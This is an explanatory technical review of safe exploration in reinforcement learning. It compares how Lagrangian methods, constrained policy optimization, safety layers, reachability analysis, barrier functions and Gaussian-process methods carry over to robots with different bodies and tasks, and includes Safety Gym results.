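# Whether safe exploration methods generalize across robot bodies and tasks

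## Safe exploration, robot bodies and three meanings of generalizing

Safe exploration is learning by trial and error while limiting harmful events, both during learning and afterwards. It is a problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent (the learning program) tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually comes to favor the actions that earn more reward. An agent that has learned nothing yet acts more or less at random. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated test environments, gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails about at the start of training and may hit somebody working nearby. A barrier would protect people from that arm, but barriers are not always possible for robots that work under a wider range of conditions, so researchers have proposed many learning methods to limit harm. They tested most of these methods on a few simulated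 robots, often very simple ones. Whether a method that limits harm on one robot also does so on a robot with a different body, or on a different task, is a separate question.

Three robots can be given the same rule, "do not touch the obstacle." The simplest is the Point robot, which *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) describes. It moves on a flat plane and has two control inputs, one for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. It can follow the rule by steering, since a modest change to one input turns it away from the obstacle.

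The four-legged robot, Doggo, has twelve inputs, three on each leg, and no single input steers it away from an obstacle. It has to learn to walk before it can learn to walk around obstacles, and it can break the rule by stumbling in the wrong place as well as by taking a bad route.

A seven-joint arm can hit an obstacle with its elbow even when its gripper is well clear. *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (2026) explains that the obstacle's position is defined in three-dimensional space while the controller acts on the joints, so designers typically enforce the safety rule at many sample points along the body. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) point out in *CrossSafe* that the same gripper path produces different whole-arm motions when link lengths, joint axes or joint limits differ. The same action may therefore be safe for one robot and unsafe for another.

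Roboticists use "embodiment" for the physical robot a controller runs on, including its links, joints, motors and sensors, and "morphology" for its shape and joint structure. The action dimension is the number of control inputs the agent sets at each step. It is two for the Point robot, twelve for Doggo, and seven for the arm if the agent commands each joint.

### The constrained decision problem

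The usual mathematical form of safe exploration is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. At each step the agent observes a state and chooses an action. It then receives a reward and, separately, a cost, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A policy, π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Write R(π) for the total reward that the policy earns in an average episode and C(π) for the total cost that it incurs. The problem is then:

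maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

A person chooses the cost threshold, d. In the simplest version, the cost is 1 at every step when the robot does something unsafe and 0 at every other step, so C(π) is the expected number of unsafe steps per episode. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own threshold, but Ray and colleagues combined all their safety requirements into one cost.

A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every collision. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can tell before training how safe a given penalty will make the agent. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may not learn anything. They also object that even a penalty that eventually produces a safe policy does not keep the agent within its limits during training. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*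 (2024) identifies a practical advantage of constraining expected cost, which is that it has the same mathematical structure as expected reward, and researchers have proved results about optimality and safety for it.

This standard is lenient, however, because it limits only the average. Suppose d is 25, and a robot has no unsafe steps in nineteen episodes out of twenty but 500 in the twentieth. Its average is exactly 25, so it satisfies the constraint. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists alternatives, including a probabilistic constraint under which the total must stay below the threshold in, say, 95% of episodes. The robot would satisfy that too. It would fail the versions in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), where the constraint must hold with probability one, even during training. A limit that applies at every step is stricter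 still for this robot, since one contact is enough to break it. So even without a change of body, two robots that their makers describe as safe may have met very different standards.

### Safe at the end of training, or safe throughout

A CMDP defines which policies are acceptable, but not when the agent must start using one. If experimenters measure only the final policy, an agent that collides repeatedly in its first thousand episodes and then settles on a careful policy could count as safe. That may be good enough when all the learning takes place in a simulator, but it doesn't protect a person standing next to a factory arm while it learns.

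Safety during learning is a stronger requirement. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it to mean that every policy the agent executes, from the first to the last, must have an expected cost of at most d. A single episode can still exceed d. The requirement is also hard to check, because an expected cost is an average over infinitely many episodes and experimenters can run only a few.

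Ray and colleagues therefore recommend three measurements: the average reward per episode, the average cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of steps. In their experiments, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the cost limit d is 25. An agent that averages exactly the permitted cost per episode during training has 25 unsafe steps in every 1,000, so the target cost rate is 25/1,000 = 0.025.

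Even a cost rate of 0.025 amounts to 250,000 unsafe steps for the Point robot, which trained for ten million steps, and 2.5 million for Doggo, which trained for a hundred million. A robot that takes ten times as long to train can therefore take ten times as many unsafe steps and get the same score.

The cost rate can also hide a bad start. Suppose a robot trains for 10,000 episodes, incurring a cost of 200 in each of the first 1,000 and a cost of 5 in each of the rest. The total is 245,000 over ten million steps, a rate of 0.0245, which is just inside the target, and the final policy is well within the threshold. Yet for the first tenth of training, the robot incurred eight times the permitted cost. If the bad start lasts for 3,000 episodes, the rate rises to 0.0635, but the final policy's cost is unchanged. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a much longer run could average away the early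 damage, but they still prefer the rate to the total because it allows comparisons between runs of unequal length.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of eight simulated tasks, uses a measure that detects this case. It counts only the cost above the threshold, averages it over training and divides the average by the threshold. The imaginary run above exceeds the threshold by 175 for a tenth of training, which averages 17.5, or 0.7 of the threshold. A run that never went over would score zero. In one task, a simulated humanoid with 17 control inputs must run without breaking a speed limit. Three of the four methods measured this way on that task went over the threshold during training, but all four finished within it.

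### The families of methods

Lagrangian methods multiply the cost by a penalty weight and subtract the result from the reward. The weight rises for as long as the agent exceeds the cost threshold. OpenAI compares the weight to a fine for collisions. The designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the agent meets that rate, so the fine goes up only after collisions have happened.

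*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presents a method, CPO, that keeps each policy update within a small region around the current policy and accepts only changes that it predicts will satisfy the constraint. CPO aims to nearly satisfy the constraint after every update, and the accompanying theory gives an upper limit on how far a single update can overshoot.

A safety layer corrects individual actions. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) train a model to predict how an action will change a measured quantity, such as the distance to a wall. The layer then replaces each proposed action with the nearest one that the model predicts to be safe. They aim for no violations during the learning process, which begins after the model's data has been collected. In their experiments, this data came from random actions,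 in episodes that ended at a time limit or a violation.

Safety filters separate the safety component from the controller that does the task, which engineers call the nominal policy. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines a filter as a monitor that judges each proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the robot safe, and a scheme for overriding the proposed action when the monitor rejects it. A learned safety filter obtains its monitor and fallback from data. The argument for separating safety from the task is generality. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) observes that safety that depends on one particular policy may also depend on that policy's task.

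Some safeguards are computed from a model of the robot rather than learned. *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) starts with a standard file describing an arm's links and joints, and the positions of the objects around it. Its program samples joint positions close to the current one, checks in a simulator which would cause a collision, and marks out a region that is very probably almost free of collisions. It then shortens any movement that would leave that region.

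Filters and computed safeguards can protect a controller that has finished learning. Beaudin and colleagues tested theirs on finished controllers and on a human operator who was trying to hit things. These methods are relevant to exploration because an agent can also learn while a filter or safeguard protects it. However, a learned filter offers protection only after it has been trained, and Tabbara and colleagues trained theirs in simulation on data that included collisions.

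### Three claims behind "it generalizes"

Researchers who write that a safety method generalizes across robots may mean any of three things, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

One meaning of generalizing is that the same algorithm works each time it is retrained from scratch on a new body. Ray and colleagues tested their algorithms in this way on three robots, and Tomilin and colleagues on several more. Only the algorithm carries over, so the new robot has to learn everything again, including what is dangerous. For many common algorithms, this means repeating the accidents. Ray and colleagues note that standard methods with no model of the world and no memory of past experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. The training settings may also need adjusting. Doggo trained for longer than the two simpler robots and used batches of data twice as large.

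A claim about transfer is much stronger, because the trained policy or filter itself must work on a new body with no further training, which researchers call zero-shot transfer. They test this on a held-out robot, meaning one whose data they kept out of training. Tabbara and colleagues trained a single filter on four two-armed robots and tested it on a fifth, repeating the experiment until each of the five had been held out. In one of these trials, every training robot had six joints per arm and the held-out robot had seven. If zero-shot transfer works well, it can give a new robot some protection starting with its first movement, which retraining cannot do.

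The remaining claim, recomputation, is that a procedure works on a new robot once somebody supplies a description of it. Beaudin and colleagues make this claim for X-Safe, which they ran on two different seven-joint arms with almost the same settings. Nothing learned on one arm passes to the other, and the safeguard needs no training on either. Its reliability depends on the description of the arm and on knowing where the obstacles are. Each arm still needs a policy that can do the task.

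Success at one of these kinds of generalizing is weak evidence of success at the others. An algorithm can work well when retrained on each of ten robot bodies, yet produce ten policies that are useless on an eleventh. A program can recompute a collision checker for any arm with a description file, but that safeguard may not help when the rule is to avoid spilling a liquid, because collision checkers don't detect spills.

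### Changes of body, task, constraint and action dimension

"A new setting" is just as ambiguous as "generalizes". The parts of the CMDP help to keep the possible changes apart.

| Change | What it alters in the CMDP | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Body | States, transition probabilities and usually actions | From a flat two-dimensional runner to a two-legged walker, both with six inputs (Tomilin and colleagues) |
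| Task | Reward, and any objects that the task brings with it | The Point robot pushes a box to a goal instead of driving there itself (Ray and colleagues) |
| Constraint | Cost function or threshold | The speed limit for the same running robot drops by half (Tomilin and colleagues) |
| Action dimension | Number of inputs in each action | From six joints per arm to seven, which is also a change of body (Tabbara and colleagues) |

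Action dimension is a poor stand-in for a robot's body. In CRAX, the Point robot and a two-link arm both have two inputs but almost nothing else in common. Action dimension can also differ from degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways a body can move. The CRAX humanoid has 23 degrees of freedom but 17 inputs. The designer partly chooses the action dimension. An agent can command every joint of an arm, or it can command only the gripper's position and orientation and leave the joints to a separate calculation, in which case an extra joint adds no input. Tabbara and colleagues built filters of both kinds. The choice can affect safety because, as Ray and colleagues warn, methods that correct individual actions can be sensitive to how the designer has defined those actions.

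Changing the robot's body also tends to change the constraint, even when the rule is worded the same way. For the two-link arm, Tomilin and colleagues assign a cost when any part of either link enters a forbidden area. For a two-legged walker on a path with hazards, the cost depends on how far a foot steps into one. Both are versions of "keep out of the hazard", but a threshold of 25 represents a different amount of danger in each.

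Ray and colleagues proposed two transfer tests for future work. One changes the safety requirements but keeps the task the same, and the other changes the task but keeps the requirements the same. An agent could pass both tests using only its original robot body.

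## Theory: where the robot's body enters each method

A safety guarantee means that the robot stays within its limits if certain assumptions hold. The proofs rarely refer to wheels or legs, so they cover any robot that meets the assumptions. However, many assumptions concern things that change with the body, such as braking power or the accuracy of a learned model.

### Lagrangian methods

Lagrangian methods turn the constrained problem into a contest between the policy, π, and the penalty weight, λ. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, a benchmark of safe learning algorithms, write it in a form equivalent to:

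max over λ ≥ 0, min over π, of −R(π) + λ(C(π) − d)

Training the policy reduces this expression by raising the reward R or lowering the cost C. Adjusting the weight increases the expression, so the weight falls again when the cost is below the threshold d.

In practice, the program alternates between the two. After running policy number k, it sets:

λ(k+1) = max(0, λ(k) + α(C(π(k)) − d))

Here α is a learning rate. Because the weight rises only after violations, a low learning rate prolongs them. Achiam and colleagues used α = 0.01 for a simulated four-legged "ant". Suppose the ant needs a weight of 1 to stay within its threshold, the weight starts at 0, and the ant exceeds the threshold by 20 per episode. Each update adds 0.2, so the weight reaches 1 after five updates. Each of their updates used 100,000 steps, in episodes of 500 steps, so the ant would exceed its threshold for about a thousand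 episodes. At α = 0.001, which they also tried, it would do so for about ten thousand episodes.

A designer can start with a large weight instead. A starting weight of 1,000 kept the point robot's cost within the threshold, but it could reduce the reward substantially. A large starting weight may also not help for long, because the weight a robot needs changes as it learns new skills. The ant stayed roughly within its threshold until it learned to run, at around the 350th update. Its cost then jumped, because running raised the necessary weight faster than the algorithm could adjust. A body that goes abruptly from stumbling to running is therefore likely to be harder for a Lagrangian method than one that can drive from the first episode.

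Zhao and colleagues note that the method is not theoretically guaranteed to satisfy the constraint, and Achiam and colleagues point out that the policy is sure to satisfy it only at convergence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against confusing such methods with a hard safety filter. Changing the robot's body therefore removes no formal protection during learning, because these methods don't provide any.

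### Constrained policy optimization

CPO calculates its penalty from scratch at every update, which removes the lag, but it must evaluate each new policy before that policy has run. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that a new policy's cost cannot be calculated from the old policy's data alone. CPO therefore uses a substitute that matches the true cost, in both value and slope, at the old policy.

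The substitute relies on cost advantages. The cost advantage of an action is the extra cost to expect from taking that action once and then returning to the old policy, compared with following the old policy throughout. In its ideal form, the update is:

maximize the average reward advantage of π
subject to C(π(k)) + (average cost advantage of π)/(1 − γ) ≤ d
and D(π, π(k)) ≤ δ

The averages run over the states that the old policy visits. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how differently two policies choose their actions, and δ is the largest change allowed in one update. The discount factor, γ, is slightly below 1. In this theory, a cost that arises t steps in the future counts for γ^t of its full amount. Achiam and colleagues proved that the new policy's cost obeys:

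C(π(k+1)) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

The quantity ε is the size of the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state.

This bound is very loose at the experiments' settings of γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, where its second term is about 5,600ε. If the cost is 0 or 1 at each step, the discounted total can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.995) = 200. The ant's threshold was 10, so the bound rules out no possible total unless ε is below about 0.034. Experimenters can't check whether it is, because ε is a maximum over all states, including ones the robot has never visited.

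The bound also assumes an exact solution. The working algorithm uses a batch of samples to estimate the old policy's cost, the gradients of reward and cost, and the curvature of D. It solves a simplified problem in which cost changes linearly with the policy's parameters, then shrinks the step until the sampled estimates satisfy the constraint. If the simplified problem has no solution, the algorithm takes a step meant only to reduce the cost.

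The action dimension doesn't appear in the bound, but the robot's body affects the estimates. Achiam and colleagues estimated the cost advantage from a mix of long sums of observed costs, which are noisy, and a learned prediction, and they had to choose how much weight to give each. The choice made no difference for the point robot, but for the ant and the humanoid, relying fully on the long sums greatly exaggerated the size of the cost gradient, and CPO took unsafe steps. They also added a safety margin by penalizing the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state soon, which on the task of running in a circle meant within 5 steps for the point robot and 20 for the ant and the humanoid.

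### Exploration noise in many inputs

Policies of this kind explore by adding random noise to every input. Suppose the robot has n inputs and the noise in each is independent, with mean zero and standard deviation s. The average squared length of the noise vector is then s² + s² + … = ns², so its typical length is s√n, or about 1.4s for two inputs and 4.1s for seventeen.

Whether a larger random push is more dangerous depends on which inputs affect safety. If only one input can cause a collision, noise in the other sixteen does no harm. But if all seventeen affect the robot's balance equally, the disturbances accumulate, and their combined effect grows with the square root of the number of inputs. The designer can reduce the noise scale s to compensate, but each joint then explores less.

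The shift that CPO allows in each input also shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs, n. If the noise is Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation s, shifting the average action by Δ in every input gives a KL divergence of D = nΔ²/(2s²), which CPO limits to δ. With δ = 0.01, an update can shift each of two inputs by 0.1s, but each of seventeen by only 0.034s. CPO may therefore need more updates, and more time exploring, to change a complex body's behavior by the same amount per joint.

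### Safety layers

The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues monitors a signal c, such as closeness to a wall, that must not exceed a limit L. It predicts the signal's next value as c + g·a, where a is the action and g is a list of slopes, one for each input. To get g·a, it multiplies each input by its slope and adds the results. A small neural network calculates g from the current state.

Let p be the action that the policy proposes. If c + g·p ≤ L, the layer leaves it alone. Otherwise, the nearest acceptable action lies on the boundary where c + g·a = L, and the shortest path from p to that boundary runs along the direction of g. So a = p − λg for some number λ. Substituting this into the boundary equation gives c + g·p − λ(g·g) = L, and therefore:

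λ = (c + g·p − L) / (g·g)

Suppose c = 0.8, L = 1, g = (0.3, 0.4) and p = (1, 1). The predicted value is 1.5, which is 0.5 above the limit L. Since g·g = 0.25, λ is 0.5/0.25 = 2, and the corrected action is (0.4, 0.2), which lowers the prediction to exactly 1.

The corrected action lands exactly on the limit, so any underestimate of the next value breaks the rule. If the true response curves upwards, adding 0.25 times the action's squared length to the next value, the corrected action produces 1.05 and exceeds the limit. More generally, if the curvature is at most K in every direction and g is the exact slope at zero action, the linear prediction can be wrong by up to K/2 times the action's squared length. With n inputs, each between −1 and 1, the squared length can reach n, so the worst error is K for two inputs and 8.5K for seventeen.

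Dalal and colleagues' formula also assumes that only one constraint needs correcting at a time. They consider this reasonable for an agent moving among obstacles, because one obstacle is normally the closest. The assumption is less reasonable for an arm whose elbow and gripper are near different objects, because moving one away from its object may push the other into contact.

The formula also leaves out motor limits. If the signal is a position and the action is a force, one short step of force hardly changes the position. The slopes in g are then close to zero, and the formula can produce a correction that no motor could deliver. Dalal and colleagues allowed for inertia by starting to correct 0.05 from the walls of a corridor of width 1. They recorded no violations in ten runs on each of four tasks, but these tasks had only one to three inputs. They had also trained a separate model for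 each task, on 1,000 episodes. Their proof that the correction is the smallest possible assumes, but doesn't show, that the linear model is right for a particular body.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Some states are already lost before anything has gone wrong, such as that of a car too close to a wall to stop. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a way to calculate which states these are. Let h(x) be the safety margin in state x, for example the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a minimum clearance, so that h is negative in any state that counts as a failure. The value of a state is the smallest margin that the robot will ever have if it starts there and acts as safely as possible:

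V(x) = max over policies of the minimum over time of h

If f(x, a) is the state that follows when the robot takes action a, V satisfies a Bellman equation, which Tabbara and colleagues use as the basis of their filter:

V(x) = min{ h(x), max over a of V(f(x, a)) }

The smallest margin from now on, V, is the lower of the present margin and the smallest margin after the best next action. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable.

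Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, considers a mass moving towards a wall at speed v, with a maximum deceleration u. It can stop in time only if its distance from the wall is at least v²/(2u). At 5 m/s with a maximum deceleration of 5 m/s², it needs 2.5 meters. A body that can brake only half as hard needs 5 meters, although the speed, the wall and the rule are the same.

In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) write that the solution provides both a set of safe states and a controller guaranteed to keep the robot inside that set, even under the worst disturbance within a stated bound. They assume that the designer knows the equations of motion and the limits on control inputs and disturbances. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) lists the dynamics and actuation limits among the inputs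 to the calculation, so changing either one requires a new solution.

Traditional solvers divide every state dimension into intervals and store a value for each cell of the grid. At 100 intervals per dimension, a car described by two position coordinates and a heading needs 100^3 = 10^6 cells. A seven-joint arm has seven joint positions and seven velocities, so it needs 100^14 = 10^28 cells. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) describes grids as impractical beyond about five dimensions.

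The number of state variables causes this growth, and the action dimension matters much less. In the car example of Bansal and colleagues, the best steering command is always one of two extremes, and the sign of a single slope determines which. When inputs act separately in this way, each additional input adds only one comparison per cell.

For some robots, the equations can be split into smaller overlapping groups that are easier to solve. Bansal and colleagues describe how this technique made exact solutions possible for quadrotor models with six and ten state dimensions. A similar split is harder to find for an arm driven by joint torques, because each joint's acceleration generally depends on the positions and velocities of the others. A simplified model can also be enough. They report that a real quadrotor learned by reinforcement learning without crashing, although its safety analysis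 treated it as a point mass.

### What learned value functions give up

A neural network can estimate V from sampled states without a grid. The Bellman equation above is a poor training target, however, because repeated updates need not converge to one answer. Tabbara and colleagues use a discounted target instead:

y = (1 − γ)h(x) + γ min{ h(x), max over a of Q(x′, a) }

Here x′ is the next state and Q is the network's current estimate of the value of taking an action there. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this kind of discounting guarantees convergence to a unique solution.

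That solution differs from V. Suppose that a crash is unavoidable and that h is 1 until the impact and −1 from then on. The true value is −1 at every step, but the discounted value k steps before the impact is 1 − 2γ^k. With γ = 0.99, this is positive whenever the impact is 69 or more steps away, so even a perfectly trained network would label those states as safe. A value of γ closer to 1 gives earlier warning, but Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, point out that γ also controls how stable the training is.

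Chen and colleagues proposed a target that controls accuracy and stability with separate settings, and applied it to a humanoid with 37 degrees of freedom, far too many for any grid. But their network estimates only whether the robot's current policy will stay safe, whereas V indicates whether the best possible policy would. Because their runs were of limited length, they assumed that a robot that was safe at the end of an episode would remain safe, and they acknowledge that this can bias the labels.

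Training error is another problem. Tabbara (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, notes that the value a network predicts for a state may differ from the margin the robot actually achieves by following the learned safe policy. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, warn that the learned set of safe states may include states that are unsafe.

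Both papers recover a probabilistic guarantee by testing the learned function on samples. The guarantee covers the system that produced the samples, so a new body requires new tests. *ConDR* (2026) describes a learned solution that may label safe states unsafe but never labels unsafe states safe. This solution is also specific to one set of dynamics.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the search over all possible futures with a test of the present moment. Let u be the robot's inputs, and let ḣ(x, u) be the rate at which the margin h changes. Then h is a barrier function if, in every state that the guarantee covers, the robot has some permitted input that satisfies:

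ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The function α increases with h and is zero when h is zero, so the margin can shrink quickly while it is large but cannot shrink once it reaches zero. If a controller always satisfies this condition and its commands vary smoothly enough with the state, a robot that starts in the region where h is at least zero never leaves it.

Kim argues that researchers often assume, without checking, the crucial condition that a permitted input always exists. He calls h a candidate until someone has verified this condition under the robot's real input limits. Distance to a wall, an obvious candidate, fails when a mass is touching the wall and still moving towards it, because no finite force can stop the mass instantly.

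He tested how much this matters in simulation, running 100 random trials per setting with ten fixed obstacles in each. A naive rule required only that the robot's predicted position a step or two ahead be free of collisions. Under this rule, a disk that obeyed velocity commands never collided, and neither did a three-joint arm that obeyed joint-velocity commands. A disk that obeyed acceleration commands collided in 87% to 93% of trials. The arm had more inputs than the accelerating disk, but the simulated arm stopped as soon as its command was zero. A safety demonstration on such an arm, even one with many joints, therefore reveals little about an arm with momentum.

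A barrier function designed for acceleration commands did much better on the same disk. With cautious settings of α, the disk had no collisions at any of the five speed limits Kim tried, but with the steepest setting it collided in 50% to 82% of trials. Moving obstacles make collisions hard to avoid even for robots that can stop instantly. With 20 moving obstacles, adding a barrier filter to a trained policy reduced its collision rate from 19.4% to 10.8%.

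*On the Degree of Safety* (Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt, 2026) distinguishes two possible causes when no permitted input satisfies the rule. The robot may be physically unable to stay in the chosen set, or it may be able to stay but h describes the set poorly. A better h solves only the second problem. The paper proposes a measure of how much control authority a robot needs to stay in a given set, which designers can use to choose stronger actuators or a smaller set.

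An additional input can make the rule easier to satisfy. If each input has its own limits and can be set to zero, a new one adds an option without removing any, as long as the rest of the body stays the same. In practice the rest of the body seldom stays the same, because an extra joint adds mass and another link that can hit something.

### Hard guarantees and the model behind them

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) grades methods by the strength of their guarantees. It places CPO among methods with soft constraints, which can be unsafe during training, and the safety layer among those with probabilistic guarantees. Hard guarantees, which hold during both training and use, require a model that covers every possible safety-relevant behavior of the real robot and its surroundings. The model can be much simpler than the robot, as long as it errs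 towards including too many behaviors.

With such a model, the proof is short. The robot starts in a state where at least one action can be verified as safe, and every verified action leads only to other such states, so the robot can continue safely until the episode ends. A program can enforce this by replacing unsafe actions with a fallback, by replacing them with the nearest verified action, or by letting the agent choose only among verified actions. Krasowski and colleagues tested all three methods on a pendulum and a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, and none caused a violation.

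The safety proof holds in any number of dimensions, but some ways of implementing it exclude many safe actions as the number of dimensions grows. One implementation for continuous actions restricts the agent to a box that fits inside the set of verified actions. If that set were a ball, the largest box would fill 64% of it with two inputs but only 3% with seven. The robot with seven inputs would be just as safe, but it would lose access to nearly all of its safe actions. Only three of the 47 provably safe learning papers surveyed involved robotic manipulation.

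### Gaussian-process methods

SafeOpt, an algorithm for tuning a controller's settings, uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result of every untried combination of settings and estimates each prediction's uncertainty. An engineer supplies at least one combination known to be safe. SafeOpt then tries only combinations whose pessimistic prediction is within the safety limit, and each trial reduces the uncertainty about similar combinations. If safety varies with the settings as smoothly as the model assumes, then with high probability every trial is safe.

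The problem's dimension is the number of adjustable settings, so tuning two settings on a four-legged robot with twelve motors is a two-dimensional problem. Standard SafeOpt evaluates a grid, so at 100 values per setting, two settings give 10^4 combinations and twelve give 10^24. High-dimensional variants avoid the grid by searching along one line at a time or by moving a swarm of candidate points. They still need a safe starting point and a valid smoothness assumption, and a new body can invalidate both.

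Other methods model the robot's motion itself. *ActSafe* (2024) proves that if the dynamics are smooth in a known way, its exploration is safe and finds a nearly optimal policy in a finite number of episodes. Foot contact with the ground may not fit this assumption well, because forces change abruptly when the foot lands.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) contains a theorem with an explicit term for the size of the body. The agent switches to a cautious backup policy whenever the cost so far, plus a pessimistic estimate of the cost to come, reaches the threshold. If the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate, every training episode satisfies the constraint with a probability the designer chooses. The amount of pessimism is proportional to 1 + √D, where D is now the number of state dimensions, which gives 2.7 for the three-state car and 4.7 for the fourteen-state arm. The guarantee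 holds for both bodies, but all else being equal, the arm must hand control to its backup policy sooner.

### Which guarantees carry over to a new body

All of these theorems remain true when the robot changes, but how practical they are to reuse depends on how much work it takes to show that the new robot satisfies their assumptions.

| Method | Carries over formally | Needs re-establishing on each new body |
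|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian | The form of the problem, with no guarantee during learning | Everything, through retraining |
| CPO | The bound on a single update's overshoot | Estimates of costs and gradients |
| Safety layer | The smallest correction for a linear model | The slopes, their accuracy and the size of the margin |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Safety inside the computed set | The set itself, from new dynamics and input limits |
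| Barrier function | Safety wherever h is valid | A permitted input in every covered state |
| Provably safe learning | The step-by-step safety proof | A model that covers the new robot's behavior |
| Gaussian process | Safety with high probability | Smoothness, accurate uncertainty and a safe start |

CPO's bound carries over most fully between robot bodies because it holds for any CMDP, but it is too loose to offer much protection. The guarantees that would protect a robot from its first movement onward require knowing that robot's dynamics and motors.

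If the new robot differs slightly from the old one, engineers can reuse part of the work. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* describes solutions that cover a range of values for a few changing quantities, such as a model parameter. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) presents two algorithms that adapt an existing value function when a robot's dynamics change during operation. Either approach might accommodate a heavier load or a weaker motor. Adding a seventh joint is a larger change because it introduces two state variables, the joint's position and velocity, that the old value function does not include.

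## Retraining the same algorithms on wheeled, legged, flying and arm robots

The most direct way to test a safe learning algorithm on several robot bodies is to train it from scratch on each one. Three research groups have done this on a large scale in simulation. Their results disagree in places, partly because they used different tasks, cost thresholds and code.

### Safety Gym: three robots and three tasks

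Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym by combining three robots (Point, Car and the four-legged Doggo) with three tasks. Car has two motorized wheels and a third that rolls freely. Like Point, it has two inputs, but it must coordinate both even to drive straight. In the Goal task, the robot travels to a series of positions. In Button, it presses whichever button is highlighted, and in Push, it moves a box to a target.

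Each combination comes in two constrained versions, one with some dangers and one with many, which makes 18 environments. The dangers include hazardous circles on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes randomly every episode, so a robot cannot succeed by memorizing one route.

Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms. PPO and TRPO are standard methods that limit how far the policy changes in each update and ignore cost. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add an adjustable penalty for cost, and CPO is a constrained form of TRPO. The three robots, Point, Car and Doggo, had the same cost threshold of 25, and each experiment used three seeds. Point and Car trained for the same length of time, and Doggo trained for ten times as long.

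Rewards on different tasks are not directly comparable, so the researchers divided each one by the reward that unconstrained PPO earned. They treated violations similarly, dividing an algorithm's cost above the threshold by PPO's cost above the threshold. If PPO averaged 125 unsafe steps per episode and another algorithm averaged 45, the second algorithm's violation would be (45 − 25)/(125 − 25) = 0.2. A score of 0 means that the robot stayed within the limit. These are the averages over each robot's six environments:

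| Algorithm | Point return | Point violation | Car return | Car violation | Doggo return | Doggo violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.436 | 0.975 | 1.158 | 0.909 | 0.688 | 1.513 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.348 | 0.054 | 0.373 | 0.004 | 0.0 | 0.021 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.565 | 0.014 | 0.374 | 0.022 | 0.054 | 0.019 |
| CPO | 1.005 | 0.353 | 0.794 | 0.361 | 0.552 | 1.065 |

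Judged by safety alone, the Lagrangian methods worked well on all three bodies. PPO-Lagrangian's cost rate over the whole of training was between 22% and 28% of PPO's on each. But it earned about a third of PPO's reward on Point and Car, and none on Doggo, where a robot standing still in a safe place would have scored much the same.

CPO failed in the opposite way, keeping more than half of PPO's reward on Doggo but exceeding the cost limit by slightly more than PPO did. TRPO is a somewhat fairer baseline, because CPO builds on it, and it exceeded the limit by even more. CPO removed about 64% of TRPO's excess cost on Point, 60% on Car and 30% on Doggo, so the constraint was only about half as effective on Doggo as on the simpler robots. Ray and colleagues thought approximation errors kept CPO from fully satisfying the constraint in virtually all of these environments.

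### Walking and staying safe at the same time

Both unconstrained algorithms learned to walk Doggo around and earned high rewards, so the difficulty of controlling a four-legged robot with twelve inputs does not by itself explain its failure. The tasks also seem possible to do safely, since the Lagrangian methods found policies for several Point environments that met the constraint and still earned a reasonable reward. The algorithms could handle walking and the constraint separately, but they struggled to learn both together.

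One possible reason is that Doggo can wander into hazards before it can walk to a goal, because its designers shaped it so that random commands would keep it upright and move it some distance. The penalty weight then rises while Doggo earns little reward, and the easiest way to reduce the penalty is to stop moving. Once it stops, it no longer gathers the experience it needs to learn to walk. Point can drive towards a goal almost immediately, so it earns some reward to offset the penalty. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments did not test it.

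Reward depended on the number of dangers in the environment as well as the robot's body. Averaged over all three robots, PPO-Lagrangian's return fell from 0.354 in the environments with some dangers to 0.126 in those with many. Ray and colleagues chose the training settings by hand and warned that better tuning might improve any of the algorithms. They expected methods that learn a model of the world to do better, and later researchers pursued this idea.

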